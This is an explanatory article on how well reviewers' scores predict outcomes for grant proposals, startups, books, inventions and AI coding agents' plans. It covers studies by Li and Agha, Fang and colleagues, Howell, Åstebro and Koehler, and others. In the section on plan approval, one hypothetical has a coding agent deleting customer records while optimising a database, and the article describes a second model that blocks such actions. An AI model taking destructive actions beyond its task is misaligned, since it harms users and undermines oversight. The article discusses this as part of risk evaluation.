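# How well reviewers can predict a project's outcome from its written proposal

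## What it means to predict an outcome from a proposal

Research funders, investors and publishers often choose projects from a proposal, a written description of what the applicants intend to do. A reviewer scores the proposal or simply accepts or rejects it. Execution means carrying out what the proposal describes. The outcome is what the project later produces by some stated measure, such as citations, sales or a company's survival. Predictive validity is how closely reviewers' scores track those outcomes. The same question now arises in plan approval, where an AI system writes a research plan or plan of action and a person decides from the written plan whether to let the system proceed.

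### How four kinds of review work

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, assigns each grant application to at least three scientists on a review panel. Each writes a critique and gives a preliminary score from 1 to 9, where 1 is best. The panel generally discusses only the top half of applications by preliminary score, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). Under NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*, applications in the middle third remain eligible for funding without a discussion. In a discussion, the lead reviewer gets three to four minutes and the other two get at most three minutes each, according to NIH's *Reviewer Guide*. Every panel member then scores the application, including those who wrote no critique of it, and NIH averages the scores. Many applications also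 get a percentile, which ranks them against everything the same panel reviewed at its last three meetings, according to *Scoring and Summary Statements* from NIH's neurology institute, NINDS.

Venture competitions work faster and with more judges. *Are New Venture Competitions Useful?* (Howell, 2017) uses records from 87 of them in 17 US states. Founders pitch for 5 to 15 minutes to volunteer judges, who include venture capitalists, corporate executives and people investing their own money. The judges score privately, usually on the team, the financials, the business model, the market, the technology and the presentation. About 17 judges see each venture, and the organiser averages their rankings to decide who wins the round.

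A publisher may buy a book from a full manuscript, a partial one, or only a proposal. *United States of America v. Bertelsmann SE & Co. KGaA* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia opinion that blocked Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster, describes how editors decide what to pay. They estimate sales from comparable titles, then compare those sales with production and marketing costs in a profit and loss statement, which suggests an advance for the author. They offer more than that when they really want the book, and some raise their sales forecast in the middle of an auction because rivals are bidding. Editors also have to persuade colleagues. In the Australian Society of Authors' *Behind the book* (2024), a HarperCollins publisher describes an acquisitions meeting with sales, marketing, publicity and the chief executive, where people ask which retailers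 will support the book and how many copies it might sell over its lifetime.

Plan approval usually involves one reviewer and no score. In plan mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads the files, runs commands to explore, and writes down the changes it proposes. Edits normally stay blocked until the user approves the plan, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains. The user can approve the plan and let the agent run with automatic checks, approve it and inspect each edit by hand, or send it back with comments. Anthropic's course lesson *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* argues for early review because rework is slow when the reviewer first sees the finished change. Plan mode is optional, and on several of Anthropic's paid subscriptions, sessions start by default in a mode where the agent acts without routine approval.

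The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor. NIH (2025), by contrast, tells its reviewers to judge the application as it stands and not try to redesign it. That makes grant review easier to study, because the proposal reviewers scored is at least roughly the one somebody carried out.

### Four things a reviewer might foresee

Predicting whether a project will work out involves at least four questions, and a reviewer could be good at answering one and bad at another. For a proposal to test a new blood pressure drug on 400 patients, the questions are whether the team can find the patients and finish the trial, whether the drug will lower blood pressure, how much that would matter given the drugs doctors already have, and whether the drug will hurt anyone.

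The same questions apply to a coding agent's plan to speed up a slow website by reorganising its database. The agent may carry out the whole plan and the site may still be as slow as before, because the delay came from somewhere else. The site may get faster without anyone noticing, because hardly anyone visits the pages that improved. The agent may also make the site faster but delete customer records along the way, and the loss may not be discovered until a week later.

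NIH's review form separates some of these. "Should it be done?" covers importance, which reviewers judge by assuming the project succeeds and asking how far it would advance the field. "Can it be done well?" covers rigor and feasibility. Additional criteria for human subjects, animals and biohazards cover harm. The form has no heading for whether the hypothesis will turn out to be true, which seems reasonable for research, since the experiment would be unnecessary if the panel already knew. NIH also instructs panels to give importance the most weight in the overall score, though it is probably the hardest of the four to foresee because it depends on what other scientists do afterwards.

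Anthropic addresses much of the risk of harm after the user approves the plan. If the user lets the agent continue in auto mode, a second model checks actions before they run and by default blocks dangerous ones, such as mass deletion in cloud storage. This gives some protection to a user who missed a dangerous step in the plan, though Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety.

The outcome measure used in a study of reviewers determines which of these questions the study can answer. Citations are a rough measure of importance but are almost useless for measuring harm. Howell counted a venture as surviving if LinkedIn showed at least one employee besides the founder in August 2016, but a company can meet that standard while losing all its investors' money.

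### The statistics, on ten invented proposals

Suppose a panel reads ten research proposals and estimates each project's chance of success, defined as at least 20 citations after five years. Suppose also that the funder pays for all ten, which real funders almost never do.

| Proposal | Stated chance of success | Citations after five years | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30 | Yes |
| B | 90% | 25 | Yes |
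| C | 85% | 10 | No |
| D | 80% | 40 | Yes |
| E | 75% | 5 | No |
| F | 70% | 200 | Yes |
| G | 65% | 8 | No |
| H | 60% | 4 | No |
| I | 55% | 6 | No |
| J | 50% | 2 | No |

The **base rate** is the share of proposals that would succeed if carried out. Here it is 40%. It matters because an uninformed reviewer who rejects everything is still right 60% of the time. Base rates for real proposals are hard to find. The court in the publishing case reported that only 35 of every 100 books turn a profit, but editors had already chosen those books, and nobody knows how many of the rejected ones would have made money.

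**AUC** measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 success-failure pairs. The panel gets three of them wrong (it put C above D, and both C and E above F), so its AUC is 21/24, or 0.88, which is very good ranking.

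Another measure is the **correlation**, r, which runs from -1 to 1 and measures how two quantities move together. To calculate it, we multiply each proposal's distance from the average score by its distance from the average citation count, add up the ten products, and divide by the largest total that columns with this much spread could have produced. The products add up to 790, against a possible 8,185, so r is about 0.10. Squaring r gives **R²**, the share of variation in citations that the scores account for. Here it is 1%, so the panel is nearly useless by this measure.

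Proposal F is responsible. It collected more citations than the other nine put together, and the panel had placed it slightly below average. If F had collected 35 citations instead of 200, r would be 0.61 and R² would be 0.37, while the AUC would stay exactly where it was, because F counts as one success either way. Citations and book sales both produce outliers like F, so a very low R² can mean that reviewers missed one or two giants while sorting everything else fairly well. (The sign can mislead too. Since NIH's best score is 1, a panel with real foresight would produce a negative correlation between raw scores and citations.)

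**Calibration** is the match between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. Our panel was overconfident. It gave the proposals an average chance of success of 72.5%, but only 40% succeeded. The five it liked best got an average of 85%, and three succeeded; the other five got an average of 60%, and one succeeded. Neither AUC nor r measures calibration. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, and the same is true of r.

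Two models can rank people by risk about equally well but differ in how accurately they estimate that risk. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models for predicting heart disease that were compared on 2 million British patients. Their AUCs, which measure how well they rank patients, were almost identical at 0.771 and 0.776, but the model with the higher AUC overestimated risk. At the usual cut-off for treatment, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated model.

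A **false approval** accepts a proposal that fails, and a **false rejection** refuses one that would have succeeded. If the funder can afford four projects and takes the panel's top four, it makes one false approval (C) and one false rejection (F). The other eight of the ten decisions are correct, but F earned 200 citations, while the four funded projects earned 105 in total.

The right balance between the two errors depends on how much harm each does. If a success gains you B and a failure loses you C, approving is worthwhile when the chance of success, p, satisfies p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C). In a cancer surgery example from Van Calster and colleagues, operating on a malignant tumour does nine times as much good as an unnecessary operation does harm, so surgeons should operate when the chance of malignancy is above 10%. With an agent's plan, a failure can do more harm than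 a success does good. If it would do 99 times as much, the plan should be approved only if its chance of success is above 99%.

That rule needs calibrated probabilities. Suppose gains and losses are equal, so the bar is 50%. The panel gave all ten proposals in the table at least a 50% chance, so a funder who trusted those chances would approve them all and make six false approvals. A funder with a fixed budget needs only the ranking, because it can fund proposals from the top down until the money runs out. Someone approving an agent's plan typically has only one plan and nothing to rank it against, so a good AUC doesn't help them much. They need to know whether "this will probably work" means a 90% chance or a 40% chance.

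Real data are messier than the table, partly because funders usually learn outcomes only for proposals that scored well (range restriction) and reviewers of the same proposal often disagree (low reliability).

### Judging the text and judging everything else

Scores can predict outcomes even when they depend little on the proposal's text. If a panel knows that an applicant's last five projects succeeded, and successful people tend to keep succeeding, its scores will track outcomes even if the reviewers barely read the proposal. So it matters a lot what other information the reviewers had.

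Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2020), in *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, come close to testing predictions made from the text alone. They studied 251 experienced entrepreneurs, investors and executives who evaluated 537 ventures from short written summaries, without meeting the founders. The founders never saw the evaluations, so they couldn't be discouraged by harsh ones. But the summaries included facts about the founders, so the researchers had to test whether the experts could discern anything beyond those facts.

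Howell's judges had much more than a written proposal to go on, because they watched a live pitch and could ask questions. Their decisions also affected the outcome. Winning a round raised a venture's chance of later outside funding by about 13 percentage points, against an average of 24%, so simply comparing winners with losers would overstate how well the judges predicted success. Publishers want to know how an author's earlier books did and whether the author already has a following. An editor with a complete manuscript is hardly predicting from a proposal, because most of the writing is done and the main task left is selling the book.

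NIH reviewers now give numerical scores for a proposal's importance and for its rigor and feasibility, but only judge whether the team's expertise and resources are sufficient. The change was meant to reduce bias towards well-known investigators and institutions, according to *Washington Update*, a publication of FASEB, a federation of American biology societies. Reviewers still consider expertise in the overall score, so a well-known investigator can still have an advantage.

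Plan approval is a mixed case. The agent explores the code before writing its plan, so the plan may rest on something like a small pilot study. A regular user can also judge the plan by how the same model's earlier plans turned out.

### Three views

In August 2026, NIH called its scores "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability" and proposed to stop reporting them, even to its programme staff. Applicants would learn only whether their application was in the top quarter, in the next quarter, or undiscussed. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that scores may still reflect a real difference between the highest- and lowest-ranked applications, even if they fail to separate two that are closely ranked.

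Researchers who have compared reviewers' scores with outcomes lean towards one of three views. The first is that reviewers can tell better proposals from worse across the whole scale. The second is that they can reject weak proposals but cannot rank the good ones. The third is that success depends mostly on execution, promotion and luck after acceptance, which no reader of the proposal could have foreseen.

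## The case that reviewers can tell better proposals from worse

Defenders of review need to show that experts who read a proposal learn something about its prospects that they could not have learned from the applicant's record. A correlation between scores and outcomes isn't enough to show this, since scores based only on applicants' records could produce one.

### NIH grants, with the applicant's record taken out

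The largest test is Danielle Li and Leila Agha's *Big names or big ideas* (2015), which also appears with notes for students as Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*. Li and Agha collected 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. The R01 is NIH's main research project grant and accounts for about half of its spending on outside grants. For each grant, they recorded the review panel's percentile (lower is better), the number of papers that acknowledged the grant within five years of approval, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and the number of patents that either acknowledged the grant or cited one of its papers.

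They left out rejected applications because NIH money pays for staff and equipment, so a funded project will probably outdo an equally good unfunded one. Comparing the two would make the effect of the money look like good judgment by the panel.

With every control included, the model multiplies a grant's expected citations by e^(−0.0158) for each extra percentile point, so a score one point worse goes with about 1.6% fewer citations. The standard deviation of the scores (roughly, their typical distance from the average) was 10.17 points. For a score that much worse, the factor is e^(−0.0158 × 10.17), or 0.85, which is a drop of about 15%.

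The argument that reviewers have insight depends on the controls, which Li and Agha added in stages. The table gives the drop associated with a score one standard deviation worse.

| What the comparison holds constant | Fewer publications | Fewer citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6% | 18.6% |
| Review panel, year and NIH institute | 8.8% | 19.6% |
| Also the applicant's publication history | 7.4% | 15.2% |
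| Also degrees, experience, past NIH grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | 7.3% | 14.8% |

Holding the panel and year constant adjusts for differences in field and grant age. Older grants have had longer to collect citations, and a paper with 100 citations may be ordinary in one field and exceptional in another.

The publication history is the most important control. It includes the applicant's papers from the previous five years, the citations to them, how many were among the most cited of their year, and separate counts for papers on which the applicant was first or last author. Li and Agha counted only citations received before the review, so the history contains only information the panel could have known. If panels had just been rewarding good CVs, controlling for this history should have eliminated the link between scores and later citations, but it reduced the link by only about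 a quarter.

The remaining controls test two other explanations for the link. Panels might favour people who are practised at writing applications, in which case controlling for past NIH grants should weaken the link. Famous scientists at famous universities might also attract both good scores and citations regardless of the quality of their work, in which case controlling for experience and institution should weaken it. Neither set of controls made much difference.

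With all the controls in place, a score one standard deviation worse was also associated with 19% fewer papers in the top 1% by citations, 22% fewer in the top 0.1%, and 14% fewer follow-on patents. This counts against the criticism that panels prefer safe projects, since the scores predicted big hits somewhat better than they predicted citations in general.

Reviewers know things about applicants that no CV lists, such as who finishes what they start and whose unpublished results look promising. This knowledge could account for some of the predictive power that remains after the controls. 44% of the grants were also renewals, so panels were often judging the continuation of a project already under way. The study shows that panels add information to the formal record, but some of it may not have come from the plan.

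The effect is also small compared with the variation between grants. A 15% drop from the average of 291 citations per grant is about 43 citations, while the standard deviation was 574. Even before any controls, those figures imply a correlation of only about 0.1, close to that of the invented panel that missed Proposal F.

The relationship between scores and results was steepest among the very best scores. Li and Agha subtracted from each grant's results what the applicant's record, subject and year would have predicted, then compared the remainder with the score. A grant near the top of the ranking produced about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than one near the 10th percentile, a difference as large as the average number of such papers per grant. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was 0.0004. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the data and dispute how far from the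 top the relationship extends. Grants with better scores did not produce fewer little-cited papers, though most of the screening had happened before these grants entered the sample.

About 1% of the grants had scores worse than 50, and among those, the ones with worse scores tended to get more citations. NIH staff had funded them despite the panels' scores. Li and Agha infer that the staff were picking out a few projects that deserved better scores, which would mean that staff, like the panels, had some ability to predict a project's outcome.

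### A smaller funder, and the scatter around the trend

Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, studied a funder that their contract forbids them to name. Their employer, the American Institute of Biological Sciences, reviewed 2,063 mostly biomedical applications for the funder between 1999 and 2006, of which 227 were funded. Panels of about ten people usually scored the applications from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst). The funder didn't use resubmissions, and 80–90% of the reviewers were new each year, so reviewers scored proposals they hadn't seen before.

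The researchers added up the citations to each project's papers, adjusting for the papers' age. Projects with scores better than 1.8, the median for funded applications, collected significantly more citations than the rest (p = 0.008). The researchers then averaged the citations of projects with the same score, which gave 21 groups, and fitted a line through the averages (R² = 0.44).

That figure describes 21 averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between projects with the same score. It would be much lower for single projects. Projects with the same score differed widely in their citations, and the spread grew as the scores got better, so a project with an excellent score could be a huge success or achieve very little. Overall, 30% of the projects produced 89% of the citation impact.

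Gallo and colleagues removed one project, which had a score of 1.3 and a very large number of citations, in case it created a trend by itself. This was cautious, since keeping it would have helped their case.

The study did not control for applicants' earlier publications, so it can't separate reviewers' insight into the proposal from their respect for the applicant as well as Li and Agha's can. Neither academic rank nor budget size was related to citations, so seniority and money are unlikely explanations for the trend. The study is useful mainly because it found a trend in the same direction at a different funder, one with temporary panels and constantly changing topics.

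### The Canadian inventions

Grant reviewers usually know a good deal about the applicant, but analysts at the Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo knew fairly little about the inventors whose inventions they rated. Like the evaluators in the venture study by Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, they worked from written material and didn't meet the people who had submitted it. Researchers later telephoned the inventors to ask what had happened to their inventions.

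*Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) describes the procedure. An inventor paid a fee, about US$185 in 1995, and sent in a questionnaire with a description of the idea and any sketches, test reports or patent applications. An analyst, typically an engineer, searched databases and compared the idea with similar ones in the centre's library of past reviews. The analyst marked the idea as very good, moderate or critically flawed on 37 points, including technical feasibility, cost of production, likely competition and expected profit. A critical flaw usually meant an overall rating of D or E. Otherwise the analyst used judgment to weigh the marks, and colleagues agreed on the final rating at a meeting. The process took five to seven hours.

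An idea counted as a success if the inventor ever sold the product. Even by this lenient standard, only 60 of the 559 ideas from 1989 to 1993 succeeded, a base rate of 11%. In a second sample of 465 later ideas, 40 succeeded.

| Rating | Ideas, 1989–1993 | Reached market | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Reached market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recommended for development | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B: may go forward, but collect more data | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
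| C: go forward, returns likely modest | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D: doubtful, development not recommended | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E: strongly advised to stop | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |

If ratings of A, B and C count as predictions of success, the analysts were right about 441 of the 559 earlier ideas, or 79%. Of those 441 correct predictions, 396 were predictions of failure. Predicting failure for every idea would have been right 89% of the time.

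That person would also have missed all 60 successes, while the analysts identified 45. Of the 148 ideas the analysts encouraged, 30% reached the market, compared with 4% of the 411 they discouraged. Although most of the encouraged ideas failed, they were nearly three times as likely to reach the market as the average idea, and the discouraged ideas were about a third as likely. Higher ratings also went with higher returns. Among ideas that reached the market, the median return was 26% for those rated A or B, −13% for those rated C and −29% for those rated D.

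Experts often do worse than a simple statistical formula given the same information, but these analysts did about as well as the best formula Åstebro and Koehler could fit to their marks. Their method may have been fairly simple. In *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics*, Astebro and Elhedhli modelled it by counting an idea's good and bad marks separately, and the model correctly predicted 86% of outcomes on later ideas. The analysts' skill may lie mostly in knowing which 37 questions to ask and answering them honestly.

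The analysts were much worse at telling successes from failures in the later sample. The AUC, calculated from the table with ties counted as half, fell from 0.81 to about 0.60, and the analysts encouraged only 14 of the 40 ideas that succeeded. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 81%, but only because the analysts had become more negative and most ideas fail. Åstebro and Koehler write that the experts' forecasts remained accurate in this period, which is true of the percentage correct but not of how well the forecasts ranked the ideas.

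The counts of A-rated ideas also conflict, and much of the case that reviewers can recognise the best ideas rests on those ratings. Cummer (1998), who headed the centre, reported results from the same telephone survey in *Commercializing Inventions*. He counted 24 A-rated ideas from 1977 to 1993, of which six had sales. Åstebro and Koehler count 28 in the last five years of that period alone, of which 20 succeeded. The centre had changed its rating scale over the years and regrouped the older ratings for the survey, which may explain the mismatch, but the 71% success rate in the table shouldn't be given much weight.

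The ratings may also have caused some of the failures they predicted. Cummer reports that researchers asked 628 inventors why their ideas had never reached the market, and 44% said they had followed the centre's advice. But *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza) found that 51% of inventors kept spending time on their projects after being advised to stop, and 29% kept spending money.

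Some discouraged ideas may have failed because the advice led their inventors to stop work. If all the discouraged inventors who succeeded came from the 51% who carried on, the success rate among those who carried on would be about 7% in the earlier sample, instead of 4% for the whole discouraged group. That is still far below the 30% for ideas the analysts encouraged. In the later sample it would be about 13% instead of 7%, against 18% for encouraged ideas, so discouragement could account for about half of that gap. Åstebro and Koehler cite a separate statistical estimate that the advice had only a small effect on outcomes.

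The earlier ratings are good evidence that people can learn something about an invention's prospects from a written description, without relying on the inventor's reputation. The later ratings suggest that this ability is fragile, or that it was always weaker than it first looked.

### Rejected work and closer experts

The grant studies cover only projects that got funded. In 2009 an American stimulus law let NIH spend $1.7 billion on projects it would normally have turned down, which gave researchers a rare chance to see how such projects turn out. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes how Park, Lee and Kim compared them with normally funded projects. The normally funded projects produced 13% more publications. They also had a 7% chance of producing a paper among the most-cited 5% in the study, compared with 4% for the stimulus projects.

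Another comparison is evidence against reviewers' ability to tell better proposals from worse. At NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, 165 stimulus grants produced about as many citations per dollar as 458 regular grants, though the stimulus grants were shorter and smaller.

Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 papers rejected by a machine-learning conference and asked which ones it should have accepted if it had had a few more places. Papers chosen by their average reviewer score went on to collect more citations than randomly chosen ones would have. Choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer was no better than a lottery, to within five percentile points. This supports the view that panels' scores are informative even among rejects, and suggests that the information is in the average. But these were finished papers with results, so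 the reviewers had much less to predict than a grant panel does.

The choice of reviewers may matter more than anything else. In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) examined 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, from 2012 to 2018. They had the score each reviewer gave before the committee met, and they used a language model to measure how closely each proposal resembled the reviewer's publications. Because outcomes existed only for funded proposals, they modelled which proposals got funded and used that model to correct the comparison of scores with outcomes.

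Across all reviewers, scores predicted outcomes weakly at best. Among the quarter of reviewers closest to the topic, a score that was worse by one fifth of the ranking was associated with 20% fewer publications and 63% fewer citations. Other reviewers' scores had no detectable relationship with outcomes. Eminent reviewers, those who had published in *Science* or *Nature*, were more influential but no better at predicting outcomes.

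If this is right, studies that average all reviewers' scores understate how well the best-placed reviewers can predict outcomes. But the foundation didn't assign proposals at random, so specialists may have received the ones that were easier to predict. A trial registered as *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* is designed to address this problem by matching reviewers to proposals at random. Specialists were also accurate mainly when they disliked a proposal. They made large errors when they were enthusiastic, which fits the view that reviewers are better at rejecting proposals than at ranking them.

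This evidence has not persuaded the field that review predicts well. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), a study of 134,000 reviews from four funders, still cites an earlier literature review's conclusion that peer review is at best a weak predictor of research performance. People who hold the optimistic view can accept that conclusion, because their case depends on reviews carrying some real information about outcomes and on funders using them for many decisions.

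### What a weak signal is worth

An average difference is little help with a single decision, so someone choosing between two projects could reasonably question the value of a panel. For example, a normally funded NIH project has a 7% chance of producing a highly cited paper, and a stimulus project has a 4% chance. If the two chances are independent, then about 90% of the time either both projects produce such a paper or neither does. In more than a third of the remaining cases, only the stimulus project produces one.

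NIH, though, makes this kind of choice thousands of times a year. In 2025 it reviewed 62,592 research proposals and funded 8,161, according to the Good Science Project's *America Already Built the World's Largest Science-Vetting Machine*. If the gap from 2009 still held, about 570 of 8,161 normal projects would produce a highly cited paper, compared with about 330 of the same number of stimulus projects. Nobody could say in advance which projects would make up the difference, but a funder could still prefer the first group without knowing.

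This answers the objection for funders. It is a much weaker answer for an applicant whose career depends on one score, or for anyone deciding on a single project. It also holds only if no single failure can wipe out the gains from the other decisions. That is normally true of research grants, because the worst result is usually wasted money.

Ranking applicants by their publication records would take far less time and money than convening panels, so panels are worthwhile only if the information reviewers add justifies the difference. Li and Agha found that reviewers did add information after controlling for those records, but they did not weigh it against the reviewers' time.

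## The case that reviewers can reject weak proposals but cannot rank good ones

Many scientists who distrust grant scores still think review is useful for removing clearly poor proposals, but they think panels rank the rest in an order close to chance. If they are right, rejecting the bottom half of the pile is worthwhile, but deciding whether a proposal belongs at the 9th percentile or the 12th is mostly a waste of time. Yet that decision often determines who gets funded.

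Reviewers may be better at rejecting weak proposals than at ranking good ones because a single serious defect can make a project fail, and a reviewer can often find it in the text. If a team plans to recruit 400 patients in a year from a clinic that sees 50, the reviewer hardly needs to forecast anything. Proposals without such defects differ mainly in whether their ideas are right and how other scientists will receive them, and a reviewer can learn much less about either from the text.

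### The top fifth of NIH grants

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the NIH grants that Li and Agha had studied, but kept only the 102,740 with percentile scores of 20 or better, about three-quarters of the sample. They did this because NIH institutes now seldom fund proposals beyond the 20th percentile, and some had recently stopped at around the 10th. Li and Agha's sample included grants with scores worse than 40, which would have no chance of funding today. In 2013 NIH funded only 14% of applications, according to Science in the Classroom. Reviewers may therefore be able to tell a proposal at the 5th percentile from one at the 45th, but still be unable to choose well among the strong proposals that now compete for funding.

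Within the top 20 percentiles, each extra point (a worse score) was associated with 9.6 fewer citations and 0.13 fewer publications per grant. The scores accounted for less than 1% of the variation (R² = 0.0078). Fang and colleagues also tried a random forest, a machine-learning method that can detect nonlinear relationships. It accounted for only about 1% of the variation, and its predictions were typically off by about 600 citations.

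When the grants were split at the median of 128 citations, review scores separated the upper half from the lower half barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.54. The average score, where lower is better, was 9.2 in the upper half and 9.9 in the lower half. Of 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile score of zero, 334 produced no citations.

The paper also reports that if a funder could afford only half of these grants and chose by score, a grant from the more cited half would have a 58% chance of funding. That is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.54, which implies a chance of about 54% at most if a grant's odds of being in the more cited half rise steadily as scores improve. The difference may arise because the scores are whole numbers and no cut-off divides the sample exactly in half. The lower figure would strengthen the paper's argument.

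### Two readings of the same grants

The two papers barely disagree about the numbers. An R² of 0.0078 is a correlation of about 0.09, and Li and Agha's figures imply nearly the same correlation for the full sample before any controls. Fang and colleagues' slope is 28 times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. Li and Agha emphasise that the relationship exists, while Fang and colleagues emphasise how little it helps with a single grant. Both points hold because, with 100,000 grants, even a relationship that is almost useless for predicting what any one grant will produce can be beyond doubt.

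The choice of outcome also matters. An AUC split at the median can't show whether panels can identify the few exceptionally successful projects. Li and Agha's scores tracked those projects somewhat better than they tracked citations in general. *Research Funding*, an essay arguing for a lottery, calls the differences in median productivity within the top 20 percentiles trivial. That may be true of medians, but a funder that cares about rare breakthroughs should care more about averages, because exceptional projects raise them.

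Fang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that review cannot distinguish the 3rd percentile from the 20th. They base this partly on finding that grants scoring 2 or better had significantly more citations than all those with worse scores, while from 3 onwards neighbouring scores didn't differ significantly. But comparing neighbouring scores is a weak test. There were about 4,900 grants at each score, and citations varied so much that chance alone would typically shift the difference between two neighbouring averages by about 12 citations. The average slope is only 9.6 citations a point, so the comparison would usually miss it. The slope is probably shallower between 3 and 20 than at the very top, but the paper doesn't give a separate figure for that range.

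They also suspect that part of the correlation has nothing to do with reviewers' judgment. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while funding became more competitive, so newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. That could inflate the correlation, but Li and Agha found it about as strong when they compared only grants from the same year, panel and institute. The possible effect of budgets is harder to dismiss. When NIH funds a grant despite a score beyond the usual cut-off, it often reduces the budget, which could hold back the grant's results.

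### What happens when researchers divide by dollars

Budgets explain much of the disagreement among smaller studies. Kaltman, Evans and colleagues (2014), in *Prior publication productivity, grant percentile ranking, and topic-normalized citation impact*, examined 1,492 new R01 grants that NIH's heart, lung and blood institute funded between 2001 and 2008. They adjusted citations for field, year and type of article, then divided by the size of the grant. Percentile scores had no association with citation impact per million dollars. The investigator's earlier publications did predict it, which counts against the view that panels add information beyond what is in a CV.

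An earlier study that Fang and colleagues cite found no correlation between scores and publications in just over 400 renewed grants at NIH's general medical sciences institute. A study that small would miss a correlation of 0.09 more often than not. Kaltman and colleagues had a large enough sample that they would probably have detected a correlation of that size, so sample size is a poor explanation for why they found none.

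In *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, Lauer, Danthi and colleagues (2015) followed 6,873 cardiovascular grants from 1980 to 2011 and counted the resulting articles that were cited more than 90% of comparable articles. Better-scored grants produced modestly more of these, though the AUC was only 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Better-scored grants also had larger budgets, and scores were not associated with the number of top articles per million dollars. Lauer and colleagues conclude that studies of whether scores predict productivity conflict largely because they address different questions.

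A funder with a fixed budget has good reason to look at results per dollar, but this measure can hide good judgment. If institutes give more money to better projects, and a project's second million dollars produces less than its first, the better projects will look ordinary per dollar.

The heart institute's 2009 stimulus grants produced about as many citations per dollar as its regular ones, which illustrates the difficulty of ranking good proposals. *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) reports how much the two groups differed in size and length.

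| | Regular grants | Stimulus grants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of grants | 458 | 165 |
| Median funding | $1.87 million | $1.03 million |
| Median length | 4.9 years | 3.0 years |
| Publications per grant by May 2014 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Median citation impact per $1 million | 2.03 | 2.15 |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61), and it stayed small after further adjustments. But these were new grants from 2009, so by May 2014 a typical regular grant had barely ended, while a typical stimulus grant had been over for about two years. The regular grants had spent money on work that wasn't published yet, which probably makes the comparison a little unfair to them. Even so, it's hard to see a large difference in quality.

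### Energy startups

The NIH studies are limited because they can only follow funded projects. Startups are easier to study, because a company that fails to win a grant may still raise money, sell products and file patents. For *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, Howell (2014), who also studied the venture competitions, obtained confidential rankings of companies that had applied to the US Department of Energy for small-business research grants. The main analysis covers 5,021 ranked applications in 428 competitions between 1995 and 2013, according to *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019).

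Three outside experts reviewed each proposal for its technical approach, the company's ability to carry it out at reasonable cost, and its commercial potential. Department officials then ranked the applicants, typically about ten per competition, using the reviews and their own judgment. A separate office decided how many would get an award, usually one or two, and the officials didn't know that number when they ranked the applicants. Winners got up to $150,000 for about nine months of early testing.

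Howell compared companies just above and just below the cut-off and found that the award money raised the chance of later venture capital from 10% to 19%. It also raised the share of companies that had ever sold a product from 52% to 63%, although some may have made their first sale before they applied.

By contrast, a company's rank didn't help to predict venture capital, patents, revenue, survival, or whether the company was later bought or listed on a stock exchange, once Howell accounted for who had won. In competitions with one award, the top-ranked company was much more likely to raise venture capital than the second. In competitions with two awards, the first and second did equally well, and the gap came between the second and third. In both cases the gap was between winners and losers, which is what you would expect if the officials' ranking carried no information of its own. *Financing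 Innovation* (Howell, 2017), the published version, also concludes that the awards probably don't work by certifying which companies are good.

The best predictor of how officials ranked a company was how many small-business grants it had already won from other agencies, although 38 more grants moved it up by only about one place. Howell's later report found that the effect of an award on a company's patents, weighted by citations, fell by 20% with each previous grant, so the officials slightly favoured the companies that the money helped least.

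Howell's results are the best evidence that experts can't rank good proposals, but they have limits. The highest-ranked companies always won the money, so it is difficult to separate its effect from that of a high rank, and with only about ten applicants the ranks are coarse. The officials were also choosing research projects for a government department, which may want different things from a venture capitalist. Most importantly for the view as a whole, officials ranked only the applications they considered fundable, so the results don't show how well they could identify weak ones.

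### Would the rejected proposals have done worse?

People often assume that reviewers can identify bad proposals. Fang and colleagues cite "general agreement" on this but give no figures. Ideally, a funder would test it by funding a random sample of the proposals its panel had rejected, but none of the grant studies described here includes anything similar.

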